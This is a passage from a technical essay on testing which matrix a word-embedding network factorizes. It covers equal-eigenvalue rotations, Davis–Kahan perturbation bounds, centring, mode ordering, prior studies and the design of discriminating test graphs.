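### Equal eigenvalues

On a ring, the slowest sine and cosine have the same eigenvalue, so any rotation of the pair gives equally valid eigenvectors. If the network's components are rotated by 45° relative to the predicted ones, the cosine similarity between each component and its prediction is 0.71. At 90° it is zero, even though the components still trace a perfect circle. The average absolute value over all rotations is 0.64. A square grid has the same problem because its left–right and up–down modes have equal eigenvalues, so the network's components may run along the diagonals. An equally good match could therefore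 have produced much lower cosine similarities than the roughly 0.95 that Park and colleagues report for the ring and the grid.

Comparing the planes spanned by paired eigenvectors, rather than the individual vectors, solves this problem, because both principal angles between matching planes are zero however the vectors are rotated within them. The comparison must include both eigenvectors of a pair or neither, so on a ring it should use the first two, four or six modes after centring, not the first three.

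Another solution is to rotate the prediction to its best fit before taking cosines, but this also raises the score of a wrong prediction. Storan and colleagues therefore repeat the fit with shuffled labels. In word embeddings from four stargazing guides, they looked for the second-degree spherical harmonics, which are finer waves on the sphere. The average cosine was 0.39, compared with an average of 0.27 and a 95th percentile of 0.35 for shuffled labels.

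### Small gaps and the Davis–Kahan bound

Modes with nearly equal eigenvalues have unique shapes in theory, but a little noise can mix them. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits the damage. Let M be a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and let E be a symmetric error added to it. In the version that Yu and colleagues prove, the angle θ between the j-th mode before and after the error satisfies

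sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / min(λ_(j−1) − λ_j, λ_j − λ_(j+1))

where ‖E‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of E. The denominator is the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue.

The seven-word tree from "organism" to "fish" is a good test case. Its fitted kernel has eigenvalues 3.47, 2.71, 1.80 (twice), 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06. We assume ‖E‖ = 0.05, which corresponds to errors of roughly 0.01 in each entry.

- The mode that separates plants from animals has eigenvalue 2.71 and a gap of 0.76. Its sine is at most 0.13, so it turns by less than 8°.
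- The mode with eigenvalue 1.73 depends only on depth in the tree, and its gap is 0.07. The bound is 1.35. No sine exceeds 1, so the theorem allows any rotation.

The rotation can be large. If the only error is a term of size e linking two modes whose eigenvalues differ by g, the modes rotate by ½ arctan(2e/g). With e = 0.05 and g = 0.074 (the unrounded gap), they rotate by 27°. Each mode's cosine with the original then drops to 0.89, even though the prediction used the right matrix. That is lower than the 0.955 that the wrong matrix scored in the four-word example.

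Grouping the close modes makes the comparison stable again. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives the corresponding bound for the top d modes, which depends on only one eigenvalue gap, the one between the d-th and (d+1)-th eigenvalues. For the first five modes of the tree, that gap is 0.53, so the largest principal angle is at most 11°.

A large bound doesn't show that the modes have moved. In a two-by-two example from Yu and colleagues, the bound is twice the true sine. A more direct check is to resample the corpus and recompute the modes each time. Storan and colleagues did this for the eigenvalues of the months, and the same procedure would show how far the eigenvectors move.

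### Centring

Centring removes one mode and leaves the others unchanged only if the matrix is symmetric and the constant vector is one of its eigenvectors. The entries of every other mode then sum to zero. The combinatorial Laplacian always meets both conditions, but the adjacency matrix and PMI generally don't. The transition matrix has the constant eigenvector but generally isn't symmetric. On the four-word path, centring changes the transition matrix's mode (2, −1, −1, 2) to (1.5, −1.5, −1.5, 1.5).

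*Principal component analysis for high-dimensional compositional data* (2021) uses the Davis–Kahan theorem to bound how far centring moves the leading modes. The bound grows with the modes' overlap with the constant vector and is zero when there is none.

Centring can also create a component that matches no eigenvector of the factorized matrix. Suppose a network with tied weights factorizes the adjacency matrix of the four-word path. It learns the two positive modes: (1, 1.62, 1.62, 1) with strength 1.62, and the slope from cold to hot with strength 0.62. After centring, the slope comes first, and the remainder of the other mode becomes (1, −1, −1, 1) with strength 0.085, which is not an eigenvector of the adjacency matrix. Plotted together, the two components form a shallow horseshoe, much as they would for a Laplacian. Every candidate matrix gives (1, −1, −1, 1) here, because no other pattern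 both sums to zero and stays the same when the path is reversed, so this component can't show which matrix the network follows.

Centring the prediction as well fixes this, provided the modes that the network would learn are selected first. Centring the adjacency matrix first leaves the slope as its only positive mode, so the small second component disappears from the prediction. Storan and colleagues centre M\* first and then keep the positive modes, which is a reasonable approximation only if the discarded modes matter little.

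### Ordering by value or by size

With equal entry weights, the modes rank by eigenvalue if the network's weights are tied and by the eigenvalue's absolute value if they are untied. The two rankings can differ greatly. For example, they are nearly reversed for M\* on the four-word path when every missing pair is set to −2.

| Mode (cold, cool, warm, hot) | Eigenvalue of M\* | Rank by value | Rank by absolute value |
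|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.68, −0.68, −1) | 2.03 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, −2.76, −2.76, 1) | −1.24 | 2 | 4 |
| (1, 0.36, 0.36, 1) | −4.36 | 3 | 2 |
| (1, −1.48, 1.48, −1) | −4.43 | 4 | 1 |

A two-dimensional embedding with untied weights would leave out the slope from cold to hot. Someone who compared it with the top two modes by value would find no overlap, and might reject M\* even though the network had factorized it perfectly. The right order of modes depends on the architecture, so researchers should choose it before looking at the embeddings.

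### Comparisons published so far

A limited search of studies from 2025 and 2026 found only one that scores several candidate matrices against the same trained embeddings. In a Wikipedia experiment, Karkada and colleagues compared word2vec with factorizations of M\*, PMI and positive PMI. They did not include a Laplacian or the transition matrix.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* compares a co-occurrence matrix with its logarithm on Wikipedia by measuring how well the resulting embeddings solve analogies. It does not measure how closely those embeddings match a trained network. Nava and Wyart use only M\*, because it is the target of the squared-error loss they assume.

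The closest model for a fair comparison is a study by Storan and colleagues, who counted how often the 24 major and minor chords occur near each other in 371 Bach chorales. They proposed that M\* stays the same if every chord is shifted by the same interval, or if all the chords are inverted, which swaps major and minor. This leaves 19 free parameters in the matrix, compared with 300 if every pair has its own value. They fitted this hypothesis and seven rivals to some of the chorales and scored their predictions on the rest. The 19-parameter hypothesis predicted the held-out chorales at least about as well as the others, including the raw matrix, and needed the fewest chorales to do so. All eight hypotheses concern the structure of M\*, but the same procedure would work for choosing between matrices.

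### A test that could tell the matrices apart

The test graph needs unequal degrees, because all the candidate matrices have the same eigenvectors on a regular graph with equal link weights. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) shows that in networks linking each item to its nearest neighbours, dividing by the degrees mainly affects the first eigenvector and barely changes the other leading ones. Such a network would therefore make a poor test even if its degrees were unequal.

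The choice of graph also affects which matrices a comparison can tell apart. The table gives the cosines between the second modes of three candidates, after centring. The second graph has two groups of ten nodes. Each node is linked to every other node in its group and to one partner in the other group. An extra node is linked to just one of the twenty.

| Graph | Combinatorial Laplacian and transition matrix | Combinatorial Laplacian and adjacency matrix | Transition matrix and adjacency matrix |
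|---|---|---|---|
| Path of 12 nodes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Two groups and an extra node | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.97 |

On the second graph, the combinatorial Laplacian's second mode separates the extra node from the rest, while the second modes of the other two matrices separate the groups. A test therefore needs several graphs, chosen by calculating each matrix's predictions before training.

The experimenter should also control how often each node and edge appears in training. In a two-layer network with tied weights, the starting matrix depends on whether training draws edges or nodes uniformly. The experimenter can train the same network both ways. If the best-fitting matrix changes as predicted, that would be stronger evidence than a good fit to either matrix alone.

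All the candidate matrices should come from the same counts, with the same window and distance weights. Otherwise, a difference between windows could be mistaken for a difference between matrices. Each prediction should use the network's embedding dimension and centring, the weights its loss gives to matrix entries, and the order of modes that suits its architecture.

Some candidates have adjustable settings, such as the amount added to each count before computing PMI. The experimenter should choose these settings on some of the graphs and score every candidate on new ones, using both inner products and principal angles. Shuffling the labels gives the score expected by chance. Comparing networks trained from different random starts gives the highest score to expect, because no matrix can be expected to match a network better than another training run of the same network does.
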